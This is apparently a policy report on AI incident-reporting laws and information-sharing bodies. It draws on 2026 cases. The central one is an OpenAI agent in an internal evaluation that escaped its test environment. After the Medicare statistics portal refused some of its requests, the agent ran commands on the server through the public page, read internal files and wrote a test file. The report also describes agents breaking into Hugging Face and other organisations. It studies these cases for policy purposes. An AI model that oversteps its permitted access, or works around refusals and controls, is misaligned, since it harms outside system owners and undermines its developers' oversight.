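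The parliament's own inquiry into AI developed this idea further. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) describes the final report, which makes 46 recommendations. Under the inquiry's proposal, regulators could not use a company's compulsory report of possible unauthorised activity to penalise it, but they could still investigate independently. If a developer told the cyber agency that its agent had entered a hospital's network, the regulator could not fine the developer based on that report. It could, however, obtain the hospital's own logs and bring a case based on those.

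The inquiry also recommended embedding evaluators with "employee-like access" to a developer's systems and activities. They might notice an incident that the company had missed or did not want to discuss. The inquiry suggested relying on the international network of AI safety institutes for models trained abroad. These are recommendations from a parliamentary committee, and the government has not adopted them as law.

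Alongside legal duties, Australia's review recommended engaging with frontier companies, which Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said was one of its central recommendations. A practical reason for this is that OpenAI had sent its warning to a generic email inbox that staff checked once a day, as The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reported. A company that is legally required to report still needs to know whom to contact, and a working group is a good way to tell it.

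### British plans without a duty on developers

On 12 October, the British government announced plans for changes to legislation, new incident response and other measures, according to *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026). The AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre are to work with a ministry on containing agent incidents, and the government may change its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.

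The joint work is a sensible start. If an agent is loose in a hospital's network, officials need to know whether to disconnect the network, ask the developer to stop the model, or do both. That decision draws on the institute's knowledge of how agents behave and the cyber centre's knowledge of intrusions. But the plans put no obligation on developers, so unless the developer comes forward, the team may spend its first day looking for a human hacker. The day after the announcement, Woollacott (2026), in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, raised the question of whether the plans went far enough.

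The bill, as described in IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, would not fill this gap. It would require serious attacks to be reported within 24 hours, toughen the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extend them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. The duty to report would fall on the organisation attacked. If an agent broke into a water company, the company would have to report it if it noticed, but the agent's developer would not, even though the developer's logs might show exactly what the agent had done. The bill was not yet law in late November, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham appeared before senior MPs and IT Pro called it "upcoming".

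Burnham wants developers to report incidents, but he is seeking this through international agreement. Lynch and Corbett reported in *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* that he would put AI safety at the top of the agenda when Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. He listed swift incident reporting among four aims. An agreement could cover American and Chinese developers who would be hard to reach through British law. But it would take time to negotiate, and Burnham was speaking just after an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions that he believed AI tools had enabled.

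MPs on the business committee would prefer to pass domestic legislation first. Their report, published five weeks after the October plans, still listed the lack of mandatory incident reporting among ten gaps in the country's safeguards. They want an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of parliament, with a duty to report near misses as well as incidents. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* describes their proposed regulator, which could demand independent checks of a developer's safety claims, pause dangerous training, block a release or suspend a service.

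The committee wants this regulator to be separate from the AI Security Institute. That seems wise, because developers may be less willing to show an unfinished model to people who could fine them for what they find. In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights also called for a statutory body, to oversee AI in every sector. Ludlam, Beard and O’Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, warned that such a body might lack specialist knowledge of how each industry uses AI. This is a serious problem for decisions about medical or legal software, but less so for incident reports from a few frontier developers, whose models raise similar questions whoever uses them.

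### Reporting duties compared

The European Union and California already require developers to report. The EU's AI Act covers providers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. US Representative Nathaniel Moran has drafted legislation to create a national duty, but it had not passed and had no penalties when Collab365's *US lawmaker proposes mandatory reporting for serious AI safety failures* described it.

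| Law or proposal | Who reports | What counts as an incident | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law, serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
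| California's SB 53, in force | Frontier developers | Four kinds of "critical safety incident", mostly involving injury, death or catastrophic harm | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, not yet law | Essential services, data centres and managed IT providers | Serious cyber attacks | 24 hours | The sector's regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre |
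| Moran's draft US bill | AI developers | Dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents | 7 days | Commerce Department, which tells Congress of the most serious cases within 48 hours |
| Australia's planned law | Frontier AI companies operating in Australia | Undecided; the review suggested misaligned behaviour and hacking by agents | Undecided | Australian government |

The European deadlines come from a Code of Practice that developers may sign to show how they comply with the act. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), signatories promise to send a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, then updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The reports must cover the harm, the chain of events, the model's role, the root cause and what the company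 did to correct it. Signatories must also monitor news stories, research papers and incident databases for problems with their models, and give users a clear way to report them.

This monitoring duty addresses a weakness of any reporting deadline. The clock starts when the company becomes aware of the incident, so a strict deadline does nothing about an intrusion the company has not noticed. The deadline could even encourage a company not to look very hard.

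The definition of an incident probably matters more than the deadline. The first three categories in California's SB 53 are theft of or tampering with a model that results in death or injury, loss of control of a model with the same result, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls. It requires no injury, but the deception must materially increase catastrophic risk and happen outside a test designed to provoke it.

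An agent that reads non-public files on a statistics portal without hurting anyone or damaging anything would probably fall outside all four. A similar case in Europe would also be hard to fit into the act's definition, although a regulator could argue that the Code's five-day deadline for serious cyber security breaches applied. Copying either law would therefore not ensure that Australia is told about another incident like the one that prompted its review.

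*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) proposes a definition of a reportable incident that does not require harm. Before deploying a frontier system, a developer would write a "national security case", a set of claims about why the system is safe to release. Any later event that weakened one of those claims would be reportable. For example, a developer that had claimed its agent could not leave a test environment would have to report an escape, even if the agent only looked up the weather.

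The main attraction of this scheme is that it would cover near misses. But the developer writes the claims, and it is hard for an incident to weaken a vague claim. The case also comes before deployment, so a model still in training would not have one. The scheme would cover the Australian incident only if the developer had to write its case before giving the model any internet access.

### Whether a fine would be enough

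A developer that wants to hide an incident will compare the cost of reporting with the cost of being caught. Call the loss of business from the bad publicity *L*, the fine for concealment *F* and the chance that the incident comes out anyway *q*. A company that reports loses *L*. One that stays silent loses *L* and *F* together, but only if someone finds out. Reporting is then the cheaper choice when

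*F > L × (1 − q) / q*

Suppose, for illustration, that reporting an incident would cost a company $50 million in bad publicity. To deter the company from hiding it, the fine would have to exceed $50 million if there is an even chance of discovery, or $450 million if the chance is one in ten. SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation. The AI Act allows up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million.

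Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, has concluded that the people in charge of these companies need to be criminally liable because "it's almost impossible to fine them enough". The formula suggests that a regulator can also try to raise *q*. Embedded evaluators and protection for employees who speak up would both do this. Former employees told the British business committee about contracts and financial pressures that discourage staff from raising concerns. A company can more easily evade a duty to report when everyone who knows about the incident has signed such a contract.

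Reporting duties are hard to enforce against a developer with no business in the country. The committee noted that American and Chinese firms, outside Britain's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. Australia attaches the duties to operating there, so a company that refused them would give up its Australian customers. Stuart Harvey, who runs the software company Datactic, told IT Pro that Britain should consider a similar condition. Such a condition would work on companies that sell access to their models. But a foreign developer that publishes an open-weight model and has no Australian office could ignore the regulator, and Australians could still download the model.

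### Reports written by lawyers

Critics of mandatory reporting expect it to produce documents that satisfy the law and help nobody. Suppose an AI agent in training gets into a clinic's booking system. By evening, the developer's engineers suspect that a filter on its internet traffic failed and that the agent then guessed a default password. Other clinics would want to know about the password that night. But the company's lawyers know that a regulator will read the report, and perhaps later the patients' lawyers. They remove the suspicion about the filter because nobody has confirmed it, and the password because it might imply negligence towards the clinic. The final report is accurate and on time, but it states only that an automated process accessed a third party's system and that an investigation is under way, which gives clinics nothing to act on.

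A voluntary system might draw out more reports. The Federation of American Scientists proposed a voluntary reporting hub, partly modelled on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which American pilots and others confidentially report mistakes and close calls. NASA, which runs that system, cannot punish pilots, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. The hub would accept reports of situations that could plausibly have led to harm as well as confirmed harm, so it could gather information on events well below the threshold of SB 53.

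But aviation also has compulsory reporting. An airline must notify accident investigators of a crash whether or not its pilots have filed confidential reports. The comparison with AI is also weaker because thousands of pilots have similar jobs, so one of them can report a close call without revealing much about the airline. Only a few companies train frontier models, so readers may soon work out which one is behind an anonymous account of an agent escaping from a large training run.

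CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* recommends combining mandatory and voluntary reporting. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine cases from safety-critical industries and discusses how mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels can work together. It also treats whether to use a regulator or a non-regulatory agency as an important design decision.

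There is a good case for this combination, because a duty to report and a working group would do different jobs. The government would learn even from the clinic's unhelpful report that an incident had occurred and which company to question. The working group could pass on the engineers' unconfirmed suspicion about the password without deciding who was at fault. It would also have to act sooner than a 15-day reporting deadline. Burke claimed that the time between someone detecting a vulnerability and someone exploiting it had shrunk from about two and a half years to about ten hours. If he is even roughly right, a report that arrives after 15 days is useful for working out what went wrong, but too late to protect the next clinic. SB 53 also doesn't require the Office of Emergency Services to warn clinics.

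The two could still interfere with each other. The Frontier Model Forum's concern that exchanges may inadvertently trigger an obligation to report would apply here, since an engineer who mentioned the password at a meeting might set off a legal deadline without meaning to. Lawmakers can avoid most of this by counting the deadline from when the company discovers the incident, whether or not it tells the group. The company would then gain no extra time by keeping quiet at the meeting, though it might still hope to hide when it first knew. A short first notice, as in the European Code, would also help, because a company can report what happened and explain the cause after it has investigated.

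Regulators would also need to avoid receiving too many reports. A company that faces a large fine for omitting an incident, and none for reporting a trivial one, will report everything. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which urged Britain to adopt incident reporting, counted more than 10,000 AI safety incidents that news outlets had recorded since 2014, and a scheme that included near misses inside companies would collect many more. A small new regulator could easily overlook one serious agent incident among so many reports. To reduce that risk, it could ask for immediate notice of serious incidents and a monthly summary of the rest.

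A government that creates an AI regulator could have the cyber agency host the working group's meetings without the regulator present. This would avoid the awkwardness of Japan's financial group, where banks speak in front of their supervisor. Developers would still have to file their reports with the regulator, but their engineers could speak more freely to the clinics.

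## Do developers tell governments in time?

A legal duty to report is worth having if developers would otherwise tell governments too late, and the agent incidents of 2026 are the best evidence on whether they would. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. *S’pore asks AI firms for full transparency after Australian government hack* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Meta and Google soon said their AI had also hacked other organisations. In September, Australia announced that an OpenAI agent had got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

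The dates are incomplete and scattered across sources. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 covers the Hugging Face attack, and Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's first three cases in July. Reuters mentioned a fourth in September. The Ukrainian news site bzh.life gives the month of Google's incident in *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* (2026), which says that a Gemini model entered three companies' systems during a cyber security test. The Medicare case is much better documented because a minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) puts them in order.

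| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the developer told the affected party | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models enter three organisations' systems | From April | Unknown | Unknown | 30 July |
| Google's Gemini enters three companies' systems | May | Unknown | Unknown | Day unknown; after OpenAI's July disclosure |
| OpenAI agent enters the Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 23 September |
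| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Unknown | 16 July (the attack); later in July (OpenAI's part in it) |
| Meta's AI hacks at least one organisation | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Day unknown; after OpenAI's July disclosure |
| Fourth Anthropic case | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | September |

The attack on Hugging Face was the last of the four dated incidents to happen and the first to become public. Hugging Face noticed it itself and announced it three days after it ended, before OpenAI had worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in August that about 700 agents had taken part, which probably made the attack easier to notice. The quieter intrusions became public only later. OpenAI found the intrusion into the Medicare portal during a review of its records prompted by the Hugging Face attack.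 If Hugging Face had missed that attack, the Australian government might still not know about the Medicare intrusion.

The table leaves out far more incidents than it includes. By early October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents involving misaligned agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Most of those organisations have never been publicly named. All the incidents in the table come from four American developers that looked for intrusions and admitted to them. A developer with no entry may have well-behaved agents, monitor them poorly or choose not to disclose incidents, and outsiders cannot tell which.

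Slow cases are also more likely to be missing from the record. If an agent broke into a server in late September and the developer took as long as OpenAI did over Medicare, the server's owner would still not have heard by early December. Leaving out such cases would make the recorded delays shorter on average than delays overall. But the Medicare case became famous partly because the notice was so late, and some of the other 100 organisations may have heard within days. The recorded cases prove that long delays happen, but nobody can calculate a typical delay from them.

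### The Medicare portal

OpenAI was running an internal evaluation in which an agent had to research public spending on medicine. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal where researchers look up aggregate figures. This was between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, still 18 June in the United States.

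The portal refused some of the agent's requests. The agent then found that it could make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the program's internal files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records. Information Age reported that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact relatively minor.

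Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, did not notice the intrusion. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, during a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met Marles in person on 1 September, but they did not discuss the intrusion, according to *Culmea ironiei* by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, which relayed a Guardian Australia report. It is not public whether Altman had heard about the intrusion by then.

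OpenAI emailed the Australian agency at 2.42am on 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion. It used a public address for reporting security flaws, and staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later, on a Friday afternoon. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible, said in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* that the inbox also receives hoaxes. Because the email called the matter a "security vulnerability" and offered a briefing, staff handled it as a tip about a possible flaw, although it also described how an OpenAI model had already used the flaw.

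They began checking the claim on Monday 14 September, and a day later they confirmed it and told the Australian Cyber Security Centre. The prime minister's office, the Australian AI Safety Institute and the national cyber security coordinator found out nine days after the email. By then government staff were worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before ministers were ready. Anthony Albanese announced it himself in New York on 23 September.

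On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour by its models, along with six reports that did not include the Medicare case. Under the framework, incidents that affect an outside party go on a "Slow Track". Delaying publication makes sense, because publishing the method before Services Australia had fixed the flaw would have invited others to use it. But the same risk was a reason to tell the agency quickly, since the portal remained vulnerable all summer and a criminal could have found the method too.

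### Which delay could have been shorter

For the first 55 of the 84 days, OpenAI had not discovered what its agent had done, and for the other 29 it knew but had not told Services Australia. The two delays have different causes, so a rule that shortens one may not shorten the other.

A legal duty to report would have addressed the 29-day delay. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the Australian inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to anyone. That reasoning has some merit, because early accounts do change. Marles said in September that the agents' dealings with three other government websites appeared entirely normal, but by October OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government sites, some of it non-public. Kwon still concluded that it was better to inform people even with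 partial information, and he was right, since the agency could have taken the portal offline without knowing why the agent had attacked it.

Walayat Hussain of the Australian Catholic University proposed a 72-hour limit in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026). If the 72 hours had started on 12 August, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days sooner than it did but still 58 days after the intrusion. Hussain also wants developers to log everything an agent accesses, which might help them notice an intrusion sooner, and to produce the logs on request.

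Searching for intrusions after the fact is expensive. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day on its review, using about 7,000 dedicated processors to search some 50 petabytes of data. Few smaller developers could afford that, so they would need to catch intrusions as they happen. OpenAI has promised more monitoring of new models during training. It is also reviewing tests its agents have taken part in since November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

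A named contact would have helped mostly after the email was sent. An official who expected such messages could have read it that morning and called the cyber security centre, which might have saved most of a week. The meeting on 1 September suggests that a contact would not have made OpenAI speak sooner, even though an engineer may be more willing to phone someone she knows than to send a formal notice. OpenAI's chief executive met Australia's deputy prime minister that day, but such access does not help if the people who know about an incident have no instruction to pass it on.

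The contact also needs colleagues who can assess what developers report. Australia's AI Safety Institute has A$30 million over four years, while its British equivalent has about A$120 million a year.

A working group might have done more about the 55 days than either of the other two. Agents built by different companies seem to go wrong in similar ways, so when one company has an incident, the others have reason to search their records. If Anthropic had known about its April case by early May and described it to OpenAI, OpenAI could have started its review before the Medicare intrusion and perhaps tightened its test environment in time to prevent it. But neither Anthropic nor Google has said when it discovered its incidents, so they may have had nothing to share by then.

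The four companies already had a place to do this, the Frontier Model Forum, to which they all belong. However, a report of an agent breaking into someone else's server does not clearly fit any of the three kinds of information that members agreed to share. The Forum has not said whether its members discussed such cases before July.

Governments can also shorten the delay by detecting intrusions themselves. Kwon agreed with a suggestion that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that the official investigation would ask why government systems had missed it. The portal was old, and Gallagher asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected site. Kwon advised Australian organisations to spend more on protecting their websites. The advice was awkward coming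 from the company whose agent had broken into one, but it still holds because whoever runs the next agent may not report the intrusion.

### Singapore's request for real-time notice

On 13 October K Shanmugam, Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, said that his government and several others had asked the big technology companies for "full transparency immediately". He had met companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon during Singapore's annual cyber security conference. According to CNA's *Singapore asks major tech firms for full transparency, quicker information-sharing*, he wanted to be told about incidents in real time and to know exactly what had happened. He said that the companies had generally expressed "an attitude of cooperation" and that talks were continuing. None of them is known to have accepted a deadline.

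A company that takes 55 days to find an incident cannot report it in real time. Even after the company finds it, a faster report is likely to be less complete, and Shanmugam asked for both speed and completeness. Sending a short first notice and explaining the incident later, as in the European Code of Practice, would ease this problem. Kwon described something similar when he promised immediate notice followed by regular updates.

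Singapore's government had said a week earlier that its agencies had received no reports of attacks on their systems by unsupervised AI agents. The Australian government could have said the same on 9 September. Tan Kiat How, a minister of state for digital development, seemed aware that attacks could go unreported when he told parliament that Singapore could not rely on intruders to announce themselves.

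The companies went further in Australia than they are known to have gone in Singapore. At the October hearing, OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed a legal duty to report. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, said the company would already notify Australian authorities "within a matter of days, or sooner", Information Age reported. He also said Anthropic had looked for unauthorised contact with Australian government systems and found none.

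The companies that have welcomed Australia's planned reporting duty may well be sincere. A company that reports its own failures while competitors hide theirs looks more careless than they do, and a rule that binds everybody removes much of that disadvantage. But the law is not yet written, and the duty has no deadline or penalties, so companies risk little by welcoming it now. Their reaction will show more about their support once the drafters decide whether near misses count and how large the fines will be.

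### What a company risks by telling

Suppose an engineer at an AI developer discovers that an agent has been inside a hospital's network. She wants to phone the health ministry, but the company's lawyers ask her to wait. They have several reasons, some better than others.

The most obvious is liability, since the hospital, its patients or the authorities could use the notice against the company. After OpenAI's email, Albanese sought urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to involve the federal police. Head Topics reported that the agent had broken no current law, and that the police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. But OpenAI could not have counted on that outcome in August, nor can a lawyer advising the next company.

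Talks between developers can raise concerns under competition law. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes an attack in February in which someone with little skill used several commercial AI services to exploit weak security on a wide scale. Each AI company could see only the part of the attack that went through its own service, so the companies would have had to share information about accounts and methods to see all of it. Sharing that information is harmless in itself. But if rivals went on to agree which customers to refuse, what to charge for risky features or how long to hold back a model, competition authorities could treat that as an agreement to restrict the market, even if the companies' aim was safety.

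Export controls matter most for findings about weapons. Under American rules, giving controlled technical information to a foreign national who is not a permanent resident can count as an export, even within the United States. If a test shows that a model can explain a difficult step in making a nerve agent, the transcript may be controlled information. Sending it to a forum in Tokyo, or showing it to a Canadian colleague, could then require a licence. The rules generally exempt published information, but no one wants to publish a transcript like this. A company can usually avoid the problem by sharing only the model's score and a general description of the weakness. A ministry rarely needs more than that, but another developer trying to repair the same weakness might need the details.

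These risks do not justify the wait in the engineer's case. The hospital needs the address of the affected server and the time of the intrusion, and sharing them involves no weapons secrets or talks with a rival. Of the three risks, only liability applies, and delay may increase it if patients are harmed in the meantime.

### What the 2015 Act covers

In the United States, the main answer to these worries is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which Gold Eagle also relies on. The Act shields companies from antitrust claims, freedom of information requests and liability for disclosing personal information related to a threat, as the law firm Perkins Coie explains in *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025). Companies that share a document keep its trade secret protection and legal privilege, the rule that keeps a lawyer's advice confidential. The Act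 also limits how federal agencies may use the material.

All this applies only to "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". The law firm Hunton noted in *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* (2026) that Congress did not change those definitions when it extended the Act. Roughly, an indicator is information needed to identify or describe a threat to a computer system, such as a software flaw or a way round a security control. A defensive measure is something that detects or blocks the threat. Conduct that only breaks a consumer service's terms of use does not count as a threat under the Act.

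The Act clearly covers a flaw that AI finds in a bank's software, but it covers misuse reports only in part. GAO describes a case from June in which an attacker used several AI agents to test malicious code against security products. A developer that shared the attacker's techniques would be passing on indicators, as would one that shared messages designed to trick bank staff into revealing their passwords. But if a criminal uses a model to impersonate a grandson and persuade a pensioner to transfer money, nobody has attacked a computer system, and the Act probably does not protect the report. Nor does it cover reports of questions about nerve agents, unless they also involve hacking.

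Agent incidents are harder to classify. OpenAI's email to Services Australia described a flaw and a method of exploiting it, which would count as an indicator regardless of whether a person or a model exploited the flaw. An explanation of why the agent misbehaved, for example that its training rewarded finding answers by any means, contains little about a threat to a particular computer system. It may therefore fall outside the definition, although other developers would learn most from it.

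The Act's liability protection also covers only the sharing of information. A developer that tells a hospital how its agent got in has some protection against being sued for telling the hospital, but none against being sued for the intrusion. The Act limits how federal agencies can use shared information, but it lets them use it to prosecute certain crimes, including computer fraud. Prosecutors would still have to prove intent, which is difficult with an agent, but the exception may worry a cautious lawyer.

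A larger gap is that the Act's definitions exclude foreign governments. It allows companies to share with federal agencies, state and local governments and private bodies, but OpenAI's email to Canberra would not have qualified, and neither would the real-time notices that Singapore wants. A developer could tell an American agency and ask it to pass on the warning, which has some precedent. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), credits the Act with strengthening the response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that hacked American telecoms networks, and says that information from that work reached 80 other countries. But this route adds a step, and a foreign ministry would have to rely on Washington to pass on bad news about an American company.

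Companies that share material outside the Act have weaker reassurance on competition law. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in a joint policy statement that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The statement drew on the agencies' general guidelines for collaboration between competitors, which they withdrew in December 2024. They did not withdraw the 2014 statement at the same time, but two years later its status is uncertain. It was never binding on courts or private plaintiffs, and it covered only technical information about cyber threats, so companies would have little basis for relying on it in a meeting about chemical weapons or when to release a model.

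Two proposals in Congress would change some of this. One, section 1706 of the House's annual defence bill, would extend the Act through 2035 and add a definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). It would also require the government to be able to share indicators in real time. Defining AI would not by itself bring scams or weapons questions under the Act, so developers would probably still need separate protection for those.

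The other proposal, the ROOT CAUSE Act, would create a board inside CISA to investigate major cyber incidents, including those linked to AI. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* reports that nobody would face civil or criminal liability based on the board's findings. That might persuade a developer to explain why its agent misbehaved. But the board would have to vote before opening an investigation, so it would not speed up a developer's first report to the government. The president's AI task force is discussing legal protection for companies that disclose vulnerabilities, but has published no proposal.

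### Two lapses and another deadline

The 2015 Act expired after ten years, on 30 September 2025, and was not in force during the government shutdown that followed. On 12 November, Congress restored it until 30 January 2026. It lapsed again for a few days until 3 February, when Trump signed an extension that applied retroactively from the original expiry date and ran to 30 September 2026. The Senate voted 90 to 6 on 8 August for a further extension, as MeriTalk's *Senate Passes Stopgap Funding Bill Extending Key Tech Programs* (2026) reported, and Trump signed it on 2 September. The Act is in force in early December 2026 but will expire on 11 December unless Congress extends it again.

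The effect of the lapses is uncertain. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that industry associations told House leaders in July that another lapse would undermine Gold Eagle. They tied its success to the Act's protections. But Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) found that the autumn 2025 lapse seemed to have little effect on how much companies shared.

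Both could be true. Security teams that have exchanged warnings for years are unlikely to stop for six weeks, particularly if they expect Congress to restore the law. A developer deciding for the first time whether to disclose a break-in by its own agent has no such habit. The associations also have an interest in making the protection sound indispensable. Nobody has published figures on sharing before and during a lapse.

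Most lawmakers in both parties support a long renewal. The main obstacle has been Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee and wants the same bill to address concerns about free speech. Supporters have tried to bypass him by putting the renewal in the defence bill, and 35 business associations wrote to congressional leaders on 1 November asking them to keep it there. But the Senate failed to open debate on its version of that bill in July. Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) reports that some key lawmakers fear divisions over the Iran war and a proposed budget of more than $1 trillion will stop the defence bill from passing this year, for the first time in decades.

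That leaves the temporary funding bill that Congress needs by the same date. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* called another stopgap inevitable, and the White House said it could run until 31 March. Congress had not agreed on one as of 1 December, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*. The last three extensions of the Act were part of funding measures, so a fourth would be unsurprising, though it would give companies only a few more months of certainty. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, and Paul will lose the chairmanship. But a single senator in the minority can still slow a bill, so a ten-year renewal may remain difficult.

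## Who gets a seat, and who gets access to the model?

Legal protection makes it safer for a company to share information, but the information reaches only the people the convener has invited. Governments have chosen very different members, and several have not published a list. Hindustan Times reported that the White House's Super Intelligence Force includes Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. It also has two outside participants, former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and former White House AI czar David Sacks. The security chiefs of federal agencies have formed a separate group on how those agencies govern AI and use it to make decisions, according to MeriTalk's *Federal CISO*.

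| Body | Convener | Chair | Security agencies | Developers | Operators | Independent experts | Member list public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's financial working group | Financial Services Agency | Osamu Terai of Mizuho | National Cybersecurity Office | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon | Six financial firms, others through associations | None named | Yes |
| Gold Eagle (US) | Treasury | Not named | CISA and the Pentagon | Anthropic has said it would take part; others not named | Not named | Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute | No |
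| Super Intelligence Force (US) | President Trump | Jay Clayton | Clayton's intelligence office and the Pentagon, but not CISA | Consulted, no known seat | Consulted, no known seat | Rice and Sacks as outside participants | Partly, through press reports |
| TRAINS (US) | The government's AI testing centre | The same centre | NSA and CISA | None, though some supply models for testing | None | None, apart from government laboratories | Up to March 2026 |
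| Federal security chiefs' AI group (US) | Federal CISO Council | Not named | Agencies' own security chiefs | None named | None named | None named | No list known |
| Malaysia's mechanism | Government | Not named | National Cyber Security Agency, police | None named | None named | None named | Yes |
| South Korea's consultative group | Office of National Security | Wang Yun-jong, at the first meeting | National Intelligence Service | None named | None named | None named | No |
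| Canadian Financial Sector Resiliency Group | Bank of Canada | Bank of Canada | None among the founders | None among the founders | Largest banks, payment systems | None among the founders | Founding members |

Almost every group includes a security agency, but only Japan's group has published a member list that includes several developers. Only the two financial groups name operators, and neither lists a hospital, a water company or a power grid operator. Independent experts are even rarer. The Pentagon sponsors the institute at Carnegie Mellon, and Rice and Sacks are not AI scientists.

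Some of the missing parties may be on unpublished membership lists. Gold Eagle's unnamed partners could include hospitals, for example. Governments have a decent reason for secrecy, because a spy could use a list of everyone who receives early warnings to choose targets. But a rural hospital can hardly object to its exclusion if it doesn't know who the members are. A government could publish the number of members by sector and size, which would help attackers very little.

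### Choosing the members

A developer can send someone from its local office or an engineer from headquarters. Japan's list includes Anthropic Japan and the Japanese arms of Microsoft, Amazon and IBM. Local staff know the banks, speak the language and can come to a meeting at short notice. But the people who test unreleased models usually work at headquarters, so a manager in Tokyo may hear about a new capability only when the public does, and may need permission from headquarters to answer a question. The best arrangement is probably to have a local representative who attends the meetings and a named engineer at headquarters whom the chair can phone.

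It is less clear whether companies that make open-weight models should get a seat. They cannot withdraw a model that criminals are misusing, so a ministry may see little point in inviting them, but this also makes an early warning from them more valuable. Several of the best-known makers are Chinese, and no security agency will want them in discussions of unpatched flaws. The ministry can still download and test their models without permission.

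A varied group is not hard to assemble when the subject isn't secret. On 1 December, a conference in Washington put the telecoms company Comcast on a panel with OpenAI, the open-weight developer Reflection AI and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group. The panel was more varied than any membership list a government has published. *AI Cybersecurity Risks Put Pressure on Next Congress to Establish Safeguards* (Keith, 2026) reports calls at the conference for developers and infrastructure providers to cooperate more closely.

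Representative James Walkinshaw argued in MeriTalk's *Bacon, Walkinshaw Push Congress to Strengthen CISA Amid Rising AI Cyber Threats* that AI lets weaker attackers go after "soft targets", which often cannot afford to defend themselves. Small operators mostly lack the time to attend working groups, though. A clinic with one IT employee will not send her to a monthly meeting. An industry association can speak for the clinic, as associations do for Japan's small banks, but its staff may not know that the clinic's scanner runs on unsupported software. A convener could invite one or two small operators at a time and pay for somebody to cover their work.

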